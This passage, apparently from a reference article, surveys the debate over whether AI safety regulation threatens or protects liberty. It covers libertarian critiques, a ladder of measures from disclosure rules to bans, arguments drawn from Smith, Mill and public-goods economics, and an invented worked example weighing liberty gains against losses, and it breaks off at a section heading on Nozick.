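# Arguments that AI safety measures protect liberty rather than threaten it

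## The charge of statism and what the replies must show

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm through accident, misuse or loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. People in the field have asked governments for measures ranging from requiring companies to publish their safety plans to a worldwide ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Critics, many of them libertarians, accuse them of statism, saying that such measures would enlarge state power and reduce individual freedom. Safety advocates answer that their measures protect freedom, because uncontrolled machines, a handful of AI owners or a government reacting to a disaster could each damage it far more than the measures themselves would.

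The dispute is largely between people with similar political views. Classical liberalism justifies government mainly by its protection of persons, property and equal freedom under general laws. Libertarianism, its stricter form, allows force only against those who violate the rights of others. Many of the people who first worried about superintelligence held such views, so the charge of statism stings because it accuses them of abandoning their own principles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now campaigns for a ban, has long leaned libertarian, and the institute's early funders included the investor Peter Thiel, who is now one of his fiercest critics.

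### The critics' case

Much of the case concerns evidence. A precautionary rule keeps a product off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that such rules do hidden harm by keeping some products from ever appearing, raising prices, and preventing developers from learning by trial and error. He says regulation cut this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasts speculative fears with gains that companies can already measure, such as the $500 million that Microsoft reported saving in its call centers in a single year. Friedman's *Freedom First* (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, who must show that the restriction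 is necessary, narrowly drawn and unlikely to create the same concentrations of power it aims to prevent.

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary enormously. According to the magazine New Humanist, a 2023 survey of AI experts found a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century, if superintelligence arrives. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent within 30 years without strong regulation. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, rated it less likely than an asteroid strike. Estimates this far apart rest on judgment, so it is fair to call them speculative, but that does not mean the risk is small.

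Some of the uncertainty has also shrunk. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), questioned the movement's assumption that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, will lead to an uncontrollable explosion of intelligence. About six weeks later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. That is well short of an explosion, but it adds a measurement to a debate that had rested mostly on argument.

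Del Schlangen reports that estimate in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article that mainly criticizes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. One of them is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories build now. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The charge of punishing people for harms that nobody has yet suffered fits this bill well.

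Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg lent support to the complaint that rules favor large firms when he said in 2018 that a company of its size has the resources to follow added rules, while a small one just starting out might struggle. Nick Gillespie recalls the remark in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage.

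Most of the largest firms have not welcomed safety rules, which casts doubt on the claim that such rules benefit them. OpenAI and several industry groups helped to defeat a California safety bill in 2024, according to New Humanist, and two campaign groups found in 2025 that pressure from technology companies had weakened the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The effect on competition also depends on a rule's design. Requiring a license before release burdens a startup more than a giant, but a duty to disclose that begins only above a high threshold of size or spending leaves the startup alone until it has grown. The Cato Institute writer objects that any rule based on model size or computing power favors incumbents, which is plausible for caps and permits but much less so for disclosure.

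The gravest part of the charge is abuse of power, which can happen without bad motives. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, explain how in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability scarce therefore has to keep adding controls: licenses for new models, limits on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and eventually a say over what researchers may publish. The next powerful technology would bring demands for similar controls. Kapoor and Narayanan fear "a permanent expansion of government powers over what citizens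 and companies can build".

In their historical cases, some expansions of state power were reversed and others lasted. In the fight over encryption, the US government imposed export controls, proposed backdoors into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions. But the bombings that followed the invention of dynamite spurred the growth of federal surveillance, which stayed. Economists and historians call this second pattern the ratchet effect, in which state powers gained in a crisis tend to remain partly in place afterwards.

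The American government can already sanction AI companies with few clear limits, and Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that this endangers constitutionally protected speech. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer attacks proposals for the state to own AI firms or take shares in them, including Sanders's call for a 50 percent public stake in the largest. Much of the pressure for these proposals has little to do with safety, though, and Thierer himself lists job protection, wealth-sharing and national security among the motives.

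Thiel gives the fear of abuse a theological form. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes private lectures in which he introduced himself as a "humble classical liberal" and named Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) reports that in a later essay Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe treat such people as naive rather than wicked people who help to build the treaties, regulatory regimes and AI moratoriums that a future tyrant would need. Without the theology, the argument is that institutions outlive their founders' intentions.

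A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA as Antichrist*, reconstructs the rest of Thiel's reasoning. In this reconstruction, Thiel holds that AI will not be all that transformative, so its danger is modest, and that stagnation breeds conflict because people then fight over a limited pool of resources. AI is the only visible source of growth in the near future, so society should accept more risk from it. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which a person who expects superintelligence has no reason to accept. Lichtenberg objects that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss any particular regulation in good faith. Lichtenberg also correctly observes that the theory suits Thiel's investments, but that doesn't refute the argument.

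### A landlord with a key

Both sides appeal to liberty, and they often mean different things by it. Take a tenant whose landlord keeps a key to her flat.

Negative liberty is freedom as the absence of interference by other people or the state. On this view, a tenant is free as long as the landlord stays out. A law that requires the landlord to give a day's notice before entering interferes with the landlord, so its defenders have to show that it prevents more interference than it causes. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* applies this idea to AI as three freedoms: to innovate, to speak, and to choose among products. It argues that heavy regulation threatens all three. It also endorses a description of AI as "owned by people and controlled by people", and its argument relies heavily on this premise. The state is the obvious source of interference if AI systems always stay under control,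 but if they might not, interference by the systems themselves has to be counted too.

Under the non-domination view of freedom, people are free only if they are not subject to anyone's unchecked power, even power that is never used. The philosopher Philip Pettit is its best-known modern defender. Suppose the landlord may walk in or evict the tenant whenever he likes, but is kind and never does. She still has to stay on his good side, so she is not free. The notice law makes her freer, provided that she and the landlord can take the housing inspector to court. By the same reasoning, a licensing office that approves every AI model still dominates developers if it may refuse one without giving reasons, and a company on whose AI everybody depends dominates its customers however well it treats them.

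In the rights-based libertarian view that Robert Nozick set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whether the landlord may enter depends on the lease. If the tenant freely signed a contract that lets him in at any hour, his visits wrong nobody, and a state that rewrites the contract by force wrongs him. If the contract promises her privacy, his entry is a trespass and she may have it stopped by force. But if he stores gunpowder in the cellar without breaking the lease, libertarians disagree about whether the risk alone violates her rights. That disagreement bears directly on AI.

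The same measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a duty to publish a safety plan interferes very little, and it dominates nobody if courts can review how officials use it. A strict libertarian may still object that the state is compelling a company that has harmed no one.

### From disclosure to prohibition

The phrase "AI safety measures" covers proposals that give the state very different amounts of power, as a fire inspection and a ban on building houses do.

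Enforcing existing law is the least interventionist option and is already well established. Friedman would apply the statutes on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection to AI companies and add very little new law.

Light rules come next. These are duties to publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers or accept audits, with no need for permission to build or release a model. More critics of regulation are open to such rules than one might expect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the new Congress has a chance to pass light-touch rules that meet the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground between people who find AI ordinary and people who find it alarming. The policy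 writer Dean Ball defends limited rules as a guard against state control later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock contrast their approach with Thierer's preference for leaving matters to the market. They want the government to stay able to respond to a broad range of futures. In arguing for this, their institute, LawAI, assumes that some government oversight of a technology with such security implications is inevitable, which a consistent libertarian would dispute.

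Liability and insurance rely on courts and prices instead of officials. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay damages that reflect the catastrophic risks they run. He also wants insurance to be compulsory, so that a firm cannot escape liability because it lacks the money to pay. The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts most stories of AI doom, has suggested a similar scheme.

A system of private auditors goes further than the audits that light rules may require, because private bodies also write the standards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license competing private regulators and require developers to buy the services of one. Clark wrote the post that provoked Sacks's accusation.

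Requiring government approval before release lets the state block an AI system. Friedman calls this a prior restraint, the American legal term for censorship before publication. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, holds a position close to this. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) allows for a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, have called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly".

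Chip controls extend regulation from AI developers to hardware, through registration, inspection or limits on the specialized processors behind advanced AI. The United States already restricts exports of such chips, a measure Kapoor and Narayanan consider modest. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI safety institute, goes much further. He suggested to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that the most robust way to end the AI race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips. Thierer replies that the essential ingredient is code, which inspectors cannot count, and that a regime of mass surveillance would make "highly repressive state controls" possible.

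An international ban is the most restrictive of these measures. Krueger belongs in this group too, since he demands "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities". So does Yudkowsky, who has said that the United States should consider airstrikes on rogue data centers if international regulation fails. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence in the United States and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the name suggests. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A person could therefore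 favor a ban on machines far beyond human ability and still oppose this one.

The critics object mainly to the more coercive measures. Thierer himself accepts that precautionary rules may suit particular uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. Objections to airstrikes have little bearing on whistleblower protection, so a reply that justifies whistleblower protection does not answer them.

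### An accounting of liberty

The following formula is this reference's own device, and every number in the example is invented. It compares a rule with doing nothing.

A safety rule's net gain in liberty is the liberty it can be expected to protect minus the liberty it directly takes away. The protected liberty has two parts. The first is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe or takeover, multiplied by the liberty that would be lost if one happened. The second is the reduction in the chance of emergency control, multiplied by the liberty that would be lost under it.

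"Catastrophe or takeover" includes loss of control over AI and rule by a small group that owns it. "Emergency control" means sudden state orders over AI firms or models, issued under general security powers rather than a law written for AI. The "direct burden" of the rule is the freedom that developers and users lose by obeying it.

Suppose a catastrophe would remove 100 units of liberty, emergency control would remove 50, and the rule itself removes 0.5. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 4 percent, which saves an expected 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. If it also gives officials a starting point for wider control, and so raises the chance of emergency control from 10 percent to 12 percent, it loses an expected 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit. The net effect is then 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. If it instead calms the public and informs the government, so that the chance of emergency control falls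 to 8 percent, the net effect is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = +1.5. With the same effect on catastrophe, the rule can therefore reduce or increase liberty depending on how it changes the chance of emergency control. It breaks even if it raises that chance by exactly one percentage point.

A skeptic about catastrophe can use the formula too. Suppose the rule lowers the danger only from 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent, which is worth 0.1. The rule is still worthwhile if it also cuts the chance of emergency control from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. A light rule can therefore appeal to someone who thinks the fear of superintelligence is nearly baseless.

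High on the ladder, the direct cost dominates. If a ban has a direct cost of 10 and the starting chances are still 5 and 10 percent, removing both dangers completely would gain 5 + 5 and only break even. But Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. If the chance of extinction starts at 50 percent and a ban halves it, the first term alone is 25, compared with a cost of 10. Much of the difference between positions on the ladder comes from this one estimate.

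The device is biased because it adds up gains and losses across different people. A strict rights-based libertarian rejects such sums and holds that the state may not wrong one developer even if doing so produces a net gain. To persuade them, an advocate has to argue that the developer is already violating somebody's rights, as the landlord with the gunpowder may be. Supporters of non-domination can accept the sum but will count a larger direct loss of liberty from any rule that gives officials unreviewed discretion, even if the officials never use it.

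For everyone else, the dispute is largely about whether rules adopted now make harsh control later more or less likely. Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons for both answers. Their account of nonproliferation implies that restrictions on what companies may release lead to further restrictions. They also warn that policymakers who neglect ordinary measures now, such as better defenses for hospitals, power grids and laboratories, will "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that are more onerous and less effective. Both claims can be true if release restrictions make emergency control more likely and ordinary preparation makes it less likely. But Kapoor and Narayanan support these claims with historical analogies and a reading of American politics, and they cite no measured effect of any AI law.

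## Preventing catastrophe as a task of limited government

The simplest reply to the statism charge accepts the critics' own standard. Its defenders agree that the state should do only a few things, and argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of them. The argument has four steps:

1. A limited state exists to protect people from force, and from a few grave harms that they cannot fend off alone.
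2. A large AI disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack on a country's hospitals and power plants, is a harm of this kind.
3. Markets, charity and lawsuits would not do enough to prevent it.
4. Preventing it therefore lies within the state's narrow remit.

People who accept all four steps can still disagree about which measures the state may use. Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill each addressed a version of this problem and said which rules they would allow.

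### Smith's party walls

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith gave the state three duties: defending society against foreign attack, protecting its members from injustice or oppression by one another, and maintaining public works that benefit everyone but would never repay a private builder. He did not want the state to direct private industry, because he thought nobody could know enough to do it. The Fraser Institute's *The role of government* (2022) points out that Smith drew this list from what had worked in different societies, not from a theory of natural rights. That left him open to giving the state further tasks, and the institute concludes that he was not even "a principled modern-day libertarian".

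Smith's discussion of banking fits AI better than his duty of defense, which he thought only a military force could perform. Scottish banks of his day issued their own paper money, some of it in very small notes. In *On the Nature, Accumulation, and Employment of Stock*, the second book of the same work, Smith argued that small notes let people with little money become bankers, whose frequent bankruptcies could be a calamity for poor people who held their notes. He wanted the law to forbid notes under five pounds and to make banks redeem every note immediately on demand.

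Smith then raised the libertarian objection himself, that a law violates natural liberty if it stops a banker from issuing a note that a neighbor wants to accept. He conceded this but argued that governments should restrain the liberty of a few people when it "might endanger the security of the whole society". He called laws requiring builders to put up party walls, which keep fire from spreading between adjoining houses, a violation "exactly of the same kind".

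Laws requiring fire walls differ from limits on small banknotes more than Adam Smith allowed. A person who takes a sixpenny note accepts its risk, but a householder whose neighbor builds without a fire wall never agreed to the danger. A libertarian could therefore support the fire wall law and oppose the banking rule. Advanced AI is more like the fire wall case, because most of the people a disaster would hurt have no contract with the company whose system caused it.

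Smith also kept his rules few. Once banks obeyed them, their trade could be "in all other respects perfectly free", and he thought that more competing banks would make the public safer because the failure of any one would matter less. Similarly, a party-wall law requires one safeguard but lets anyone build without first proving that the house will never burn. The passage therefore supports requiring AI developers to adopt particular safeguards, or to let inspectors check them, much better than it supports requiring government approval before release, and it doesn't support a ban.

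### Mill's bridge and Mill's poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. He added that damage to others, or a probability of it, does not always justify interference. He thought government could properly take precautions against crime, but that this power was "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish, because officials can truthfully describe almost any ordinary freedom as making some crime easier. His warning applies especially to a general-purpose AI system, since nearly everything it does for honest users could also help a criminal.

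In John Stuart Mill's best-known example, a man is about to cross a bridge that the authorities know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide. The example gives little support to either advocates or opponents of precaution, because the man risks only his own life. It applies to an adult who chooses to rely on a chatbot's medical advice, but a company that releases a dangerous system also endangers other people.

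Mill's discussion of poisons is more useful, since a poisoner kills someone else. He considered four measures:

- Prohibition would be right if people used poisons only for murder, but they also have innocent and useful purposes.
- A compulsory warning label violates nobody's liberty, because no buyer can wish not to know that the thing is poisonous.
- A doctor's certificate for every sale would make poisons always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate use.
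- A register of sales would barely hinder honest buyers. The seller would record the time, the buyer's name and address, the kind and amount of poison, and the stated purpose.

Mill borrowed Jeremy Bentham's phrase "preappointed evidence" for the register, meaning a record made in advance so that a court can later establish what happened. The label resembles a duty to publish safety plans and test results. The register resembles identity checks and logs for customers who want access to dangerous capabilities, and the doctor's certificate resembles official approval of every model. Mill accepted licenses for alcohol sellers, which the authorities could withdraw after repeated breaches of the peace, but he opposed limiting the number of sellers to make drink scarce. By that reasoning, a license that depends on a company's conduct is easier to defend than a cap on how many companies may build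 AI.

Two differences weaken the comparison. First, an open-weight model has no point of sale where anyone could keep a register. Second, the register works by making the poisoner fear a trial. That does little against a hostile government or an attacker who expects to die, and nothing against a disaster that leaves no courts standing. Mill's preference for light precautions assumes that society survives the crime and can punish it. The larger the possible harm, the less that assumption holds, which gives advocates of stronger measures a fair argument.

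### Why voluntary payment falls short

Markets supply most kinds of protection, including locks and security guards, but too little of some others. Economists explain this shortfall with the idea of a public good. Cowen, in *Public Goods*, defines it as a good that the provider cannot keep non-payers from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. People can watch a fireworks show from their backyards, so few will buy a ticket, and the show may never happen even if everybody would have enjoyed it. National defense has the same problem on a larger scale.

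Suppose, using invented figures, that a system to detect engineered viruses costs $100 million and is worth $1 to each of 300 million people. Its total value is three times its cost. But everyone gets the same protection whether or not they contribute, so each person has reason to wait for others to pay, and the money may never be raised. A tax of about 33 cents per person would cover the cost. Benjamin Zycher, an economist writing for Econlib, describes the general problem as each person buying protection only until the next dollar brings him a dollar of benefit, without counting the benefit to everyone else.

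Libertarians have challenged even national defense, the standard example of a public good. Hummel, in *National Goods Versus Public Goods*, calls the public-goods argument the most sophisticated justification for state defense and sets out to dispute it. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *A Simple Proof that "National Defense" is Not a Public Good*, assumes that people will pay more for their own safety than for the power to threaten others. He argues that each country's armed forces mainly deter those of other countries, so everyone would be safer if no country had any. This is a strong objection to a race between governments to build military AI, but a much weaker one to virus detection or defending hospitals from criminal hackers, because viruses and hackers would remain even if every army disbanded.

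One country that can deflect an asteroid protects everyone. Protection from dangerous AI may instead depend on the weakest effort, if a single careless developer anywhere can cause a disaster everywhere. In that case, a limited state that did its duty at home would still have to seek agreements abroad, which brings the argument closer to international controls than many of its defenders want.

### Ball's exception for catastrophe

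Dean Ball applied the argument to AI in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026). He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation. His one exception is for catastrophic risks, meaning extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system. He argues that national defense is a main reason for having a state, so dealing with such events is a proper role of the state.

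Ball adds an economic reason. A catastrophe is a massive externality, a cost that falls on people who never agreed to bear it. If someone used an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion in damage, Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, would go bankrupt long before it had paid. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of being sued gives it no more reason to prevent a loss six times its value than a loss equal to its value. Ball also makes a separate political prediction that the security agencies will seize control of AI unless the law limits their role first.

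Ball will not extend the exception to existential risk, the idea that AI itself might kill or enslave humanity, and he opposes pauses and bans, citing skepticism about the danger. His account of the state does not require him to draw the line there. Deaths caused by an AI that nobody controls are as serious as deaths caused by a terrorist using AI, and a company that either disaster would bankrupt has no better incentive to prevent one than the other. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a response to Ball's views, argues that he is seriously wrong about the danger from misaligned superintelligence. A reader who agreed could keep all of Ball's political philosophy and still support a pause, provided that the pause would work and would protect more liberty than it took away.

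The appeal to defense has its own danger. Zycher writes that an armed defense establishment always threatens civilian government and people's rights to some degree, and he recalls that Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first US Congress, called a standing army "the bane of liberty". To guard against this threat, the United States split its ground forces among the army, the Marine Corps and the state national guards, so that officers planning a coup would have to face the other forces. Ball's plan for AI similarly divides power by placing private institutions between the government and the leading laboratories. A defender of limited government who uses the national-defense argument without dividing power in some such way gives the most secretive part of the state a claim on AI.

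### Taxes and asteroids

Some libertarians deny that preventing a catastrophe is the state's business. In *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), the law professor Sasha Volokh wrote that Congress has the power to tax people to protect the Earth from an asteroid, but that doing so is arguably immoral. He reasoned that taxation violates rights, so the state may use it only to prevent greater violations, as when it pays for police, courts and an army. In his view an asteroid, like lightning or a falling tree, violates nobody's rights. He would allow a tax to prevent mass looting if news of the asteroid would cause it. Caplan had once raised the asteroid example to show that Volokh's principle was absurd. Volokh replied that he might have to accept the absurdity, and admitted that this made him uncomfortable.

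The economist Brad DeLong took the post as proof that America's libertarians were insane. Social Democracy for the 21st Century (2011), a blog critical of libertarian economics, argued that natural-rights principles logically lead to human extinction in such cases, "a very high price to pay" for a theory it considered unjustified anyway. Robert Murphy, who goes further than Volokh and rejects even tax-funded police, defended him in Mises Daily's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. He asked whether critics would torture a thousand infants to death if Martians threatened to blow up the Earth otherwise. If they would hesitate, they too think that some rights hold whatever the consequences. The question is a good one, but a small tax is far less serious than torture, and a person can consider one right absolute without considering every right absolute.

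Murphy also proposed an alternative to the tax. People could each pledge $100 to whichever company averted the danger, payable only if 95 percent of the listed astronomers and physicists voted that it had. If 100 million people signed, the prize would be $10 billion. Signers would pay nothing for a failure, but people would still be tempted to let others sign, and Murphy relies on social pressure to counter this. The scheme would work less well for AI, because astronomers can see an asteroid miss, but nobody can easily tell whether an AI catastrophe that never happened was averted or was never coming.

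The dispute spread to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts that had included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson. Anderson (2011), in *META*, objected that a libertarian can refuse to pay taxes for asteroid defense without dismissing its importance. When Anderson proposed private asteroid insurance, Sullivan (2011), in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, asked who would buy a policy against the end of the world and who would be left to make or receive the payments.

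Volokh's principle is less of an obstacle to AI policy than to asteroid defense. A terrorist who uses AI to attack a hospital clearly violates rights, so under Volokh's principle the state may tax people to stop him. Loss of control is a harder case, because an AI that escapes its makers may be no more capable of violating rights than an asteroid. But people built the AI, and Nozick discussed at length whether people wrong others merely by exposing them to risk. Much AI policy would in any case put duties on the developers who create the danger, which is easier for a libertarian to accept than a tax on people who had nothing to do with it.

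Another worry is that this reasoning could justify a larger state. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *The Onion meets Poe's Law* (2011) suggested that libertarians resist asteroid defense because, once they allow it, the same case can be made for state protection against disease, food adulteration, environmental damage and poverty, and perhaps for a world government. The public-goods test rules out some of these, such as poverty relief, because a government can feed one poor family without feeding the next, whereas nobody can buy asteroid defense for a single household. But protection against epidemics and air pollution passes the test, so a libertarian who accepts the test has agreed to a larger state than Volokh's.

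### Fires that nobody has seen

Critics object that AI catastrophes are conjecture, whereas Smith's readers had seen houses burn and banks fail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes part of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

Scientists can estimate how often asteroids strike from the record of past impacts, and Reason's *Earth Killers From Outer Space* used such estimates to argue that a government defense program made sense. An average American's yearly chance of dying in a civilization-destroying impact was about 1 in 2 million. Richard Posner, a federal judge, estimated that people will pay about $70 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which implies $3.50 each for asteroids, or roughly $1 billion for the country.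 NASA was spending about $4 million on finding and tracking them.

The same calculation for AI depends heavily on a guessed probability. A skeptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone within a century at 0.05 percent, a hundredth of the survey median for extinction or permanent disempowerment if superintelligence arrives. That is about 1 in 200,000 a year, and removing the risk would be worth $35 a person annually, or nearly $10 billion for Posner's 280 million Americans. A person who accepts the median gets a figure a hundred times larger. Both results assume that the money would remove the whole risk, which no one can promise. Still, even a small probability can justify a serious program of testing and defense, and a skeptic who rejects all spending has to put the probability very low.

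Winter and Bullock answer the complaint about conjecture with cases in which experts waited too long. They cite some epidemiologists who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than the flu, and the International Energy Agency, which underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade. These cases show that experts can miss exponential growth, but not how often warnings of such growth come true, since Winter and Bullock chose them knowing how they ended.

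The evidence is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Ball writes that existing AI systems might let attackers devastate hospitals, banks and power plants, and he expects biological weapons to become a real problem soon. Fears of losing control of AI rest more on inference. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a response to Ball, Kristian Stout accepts that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, but asks where the risk attaches and whether a proposed rule targets that point. By that test, a rule for systems that can help with cyberattacks needs evidence about cyberattacks, which is easier to find than evidence about superintelligence. Liability depends less on settling the odds of harm in advance, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that it can work despite widespread disagreement about them.

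### Liberty and the capable state

The argument so far treats the state as, at best, a necessary evil. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, goes further in the foundation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In medieval Europe, he writes, liberty meant mainly a lord's right to govern his own estate. Individual rights and negative liberties emerged with centralized states that could collect taxes and enforce impersonal laws. He compares Switzerland, which is highly decentralized and very free but has a hidden order, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order by force.

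Hammond borrows the "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while state and society remain in balance. A state that is too strong becomes despotic, and one that is too weak cannot protect its citizens. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It may spread faster in private hands than in government, leaving the state unable to keep order. It may also make surveillance cheap, which could make the state too strong. Hammond cites a study of the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that the spread of railroads and telegraphs helped the federal bureaucracy grow by making it easier for politicians to monitor their agents.

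The history doesn't prove that stronger states produce freer people, since the twentieth century's dictatorships had plenty of administrative capacity. Hammond's argument supports a government that is competent within a narrow scope, able to test a dangerous system or trace an attack but with no authority beyond that. He expects governments to be tempted by totalitarian controls once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty.

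Others doubt that classical liberalism can cope with AI. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* argues that the tradition defends free enterprise on the grounds that competition makes everyone richer and state intervention leads toward tyranny. But leaders of the AI industry now say that their product may create a permanent underclass, and many of them, influenced by Bostrom, believe that they are building an instrument of world government. On this account, the market is producing its own successor, and leaving it alone amounts to a "top-down project to remake the world".

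Ball replied that he does not think a single dominant AI power is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which people had reason to oppose but which eventually left the world better off. That comparison supports him only if people can still correct the course afterward, as reformers did with factory conditions. Smith's view provides a stronger answer, because he wanted the state to protect each member of society from oppression "by every other member", which must include the owner of a powerful machine. Compact's charge therefore applies to those who would let the industry do as it likes, but mostly not to Smith's version of classical liberalism.

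### Permission is not competence

A state that is entitled to prevent a catastrophe may still do it badly. Cowen warns that politicians may supply public goods to suit themselves, and that government turns some people into "forced riders" who pay for projects they don't want. David Henderson of the Hoover Institution wrote in 2019 that the United States was almost certainly spending too little on asteroid defense, because officials have no more incentive than private firms to provide a public good. Reason's article expected the opposite problem, that an agency would exaggerate the danger to win money and power. A government can make both mistakes on the same subject by spending too much on visible threats and too little on important ones.

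Smith's own example is difficult for his admirers because the rules he supported for banks were already law when the Scottish banking crisis began in June 1772. In the Cato Institute's *Legislating Instability*, the economic historian Tyler Goodspeed examines the crisis. A London banker lost £300,000 speculating against East India Company stock. The news took 43 hours to reach Edinburgh, and within about two weeks only 4 of the city's 18 private banks were still standing. Goodspeed points out that Parliament had passed the rules seven years earlier, after lobbying by the largest and oldest Scottish banks.

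Goodspeed argues that the rules made a crisis more likely. The ban on small notes kept small banks out of the business, leaving fewer, larger banks whose failure did more damage. The law also banned the "optional clause", which had let a bank postpone payment for six months if it paid interest. Without it, a sound bank that was short of cash had to sell its assets at ruinous prices. Smith thought the clause made notes less trustworthy and reported that Scottish notes had traded at a discount of about 4 percent while the clause was in use. Goodspeed doesn't blame the rules for starting the crisis. Smith's proposed five-pound minimum for notes also went beyond the law of the time. Duncan and Nolan (2024), in *Adam Smith and the Bankers*, are more sympathetic to Smith and read his rules as a backstop to the competitive banking he otherwise favored.

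If Goodspeed is right, a precaution can weaken what it is meant to protect by reducing the number of firms or removing a safety valve. An AI law could make the same mistake if only the largest companies could afford to obey it, or if it forced every developer to rely on one approved safeguard that might fail everywhere at once. Goodspeed gives unlimited liability most of the credit for limiting the damage in 1772. The partners in the largest failed bank were liable for all its debts, which could be paid from their landed estates, and its creditors were repaid with interest. Shareholders of an AI company, by contrast, risk only what they paid for their shares.

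## Imposed risk as a violation of rights, and the demand for insurance

When an AI company causes more damage than it can pay for, its victims bear the rest. Economists see this as a problem of incentives, while some libertarians see it as a violation of rights. These libertarians argue that exposing people to a serious risk of death, without their consent and without paying them, is already aggression. On this view, a government that stops the company is doing what the police do when they stop a burglar, and needs no new power to do so. The argument is stricter than Mill's harm principle because it rests on the claims of each exposed person rather than on society's interest in preventing harm.

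The hard part is deciding which risks violate rights. Drivers, pilots and people who light candles in apartment buildings all put strangers in some danger, but hardly anyone calls them aggressors.

### Nozick on risky acts

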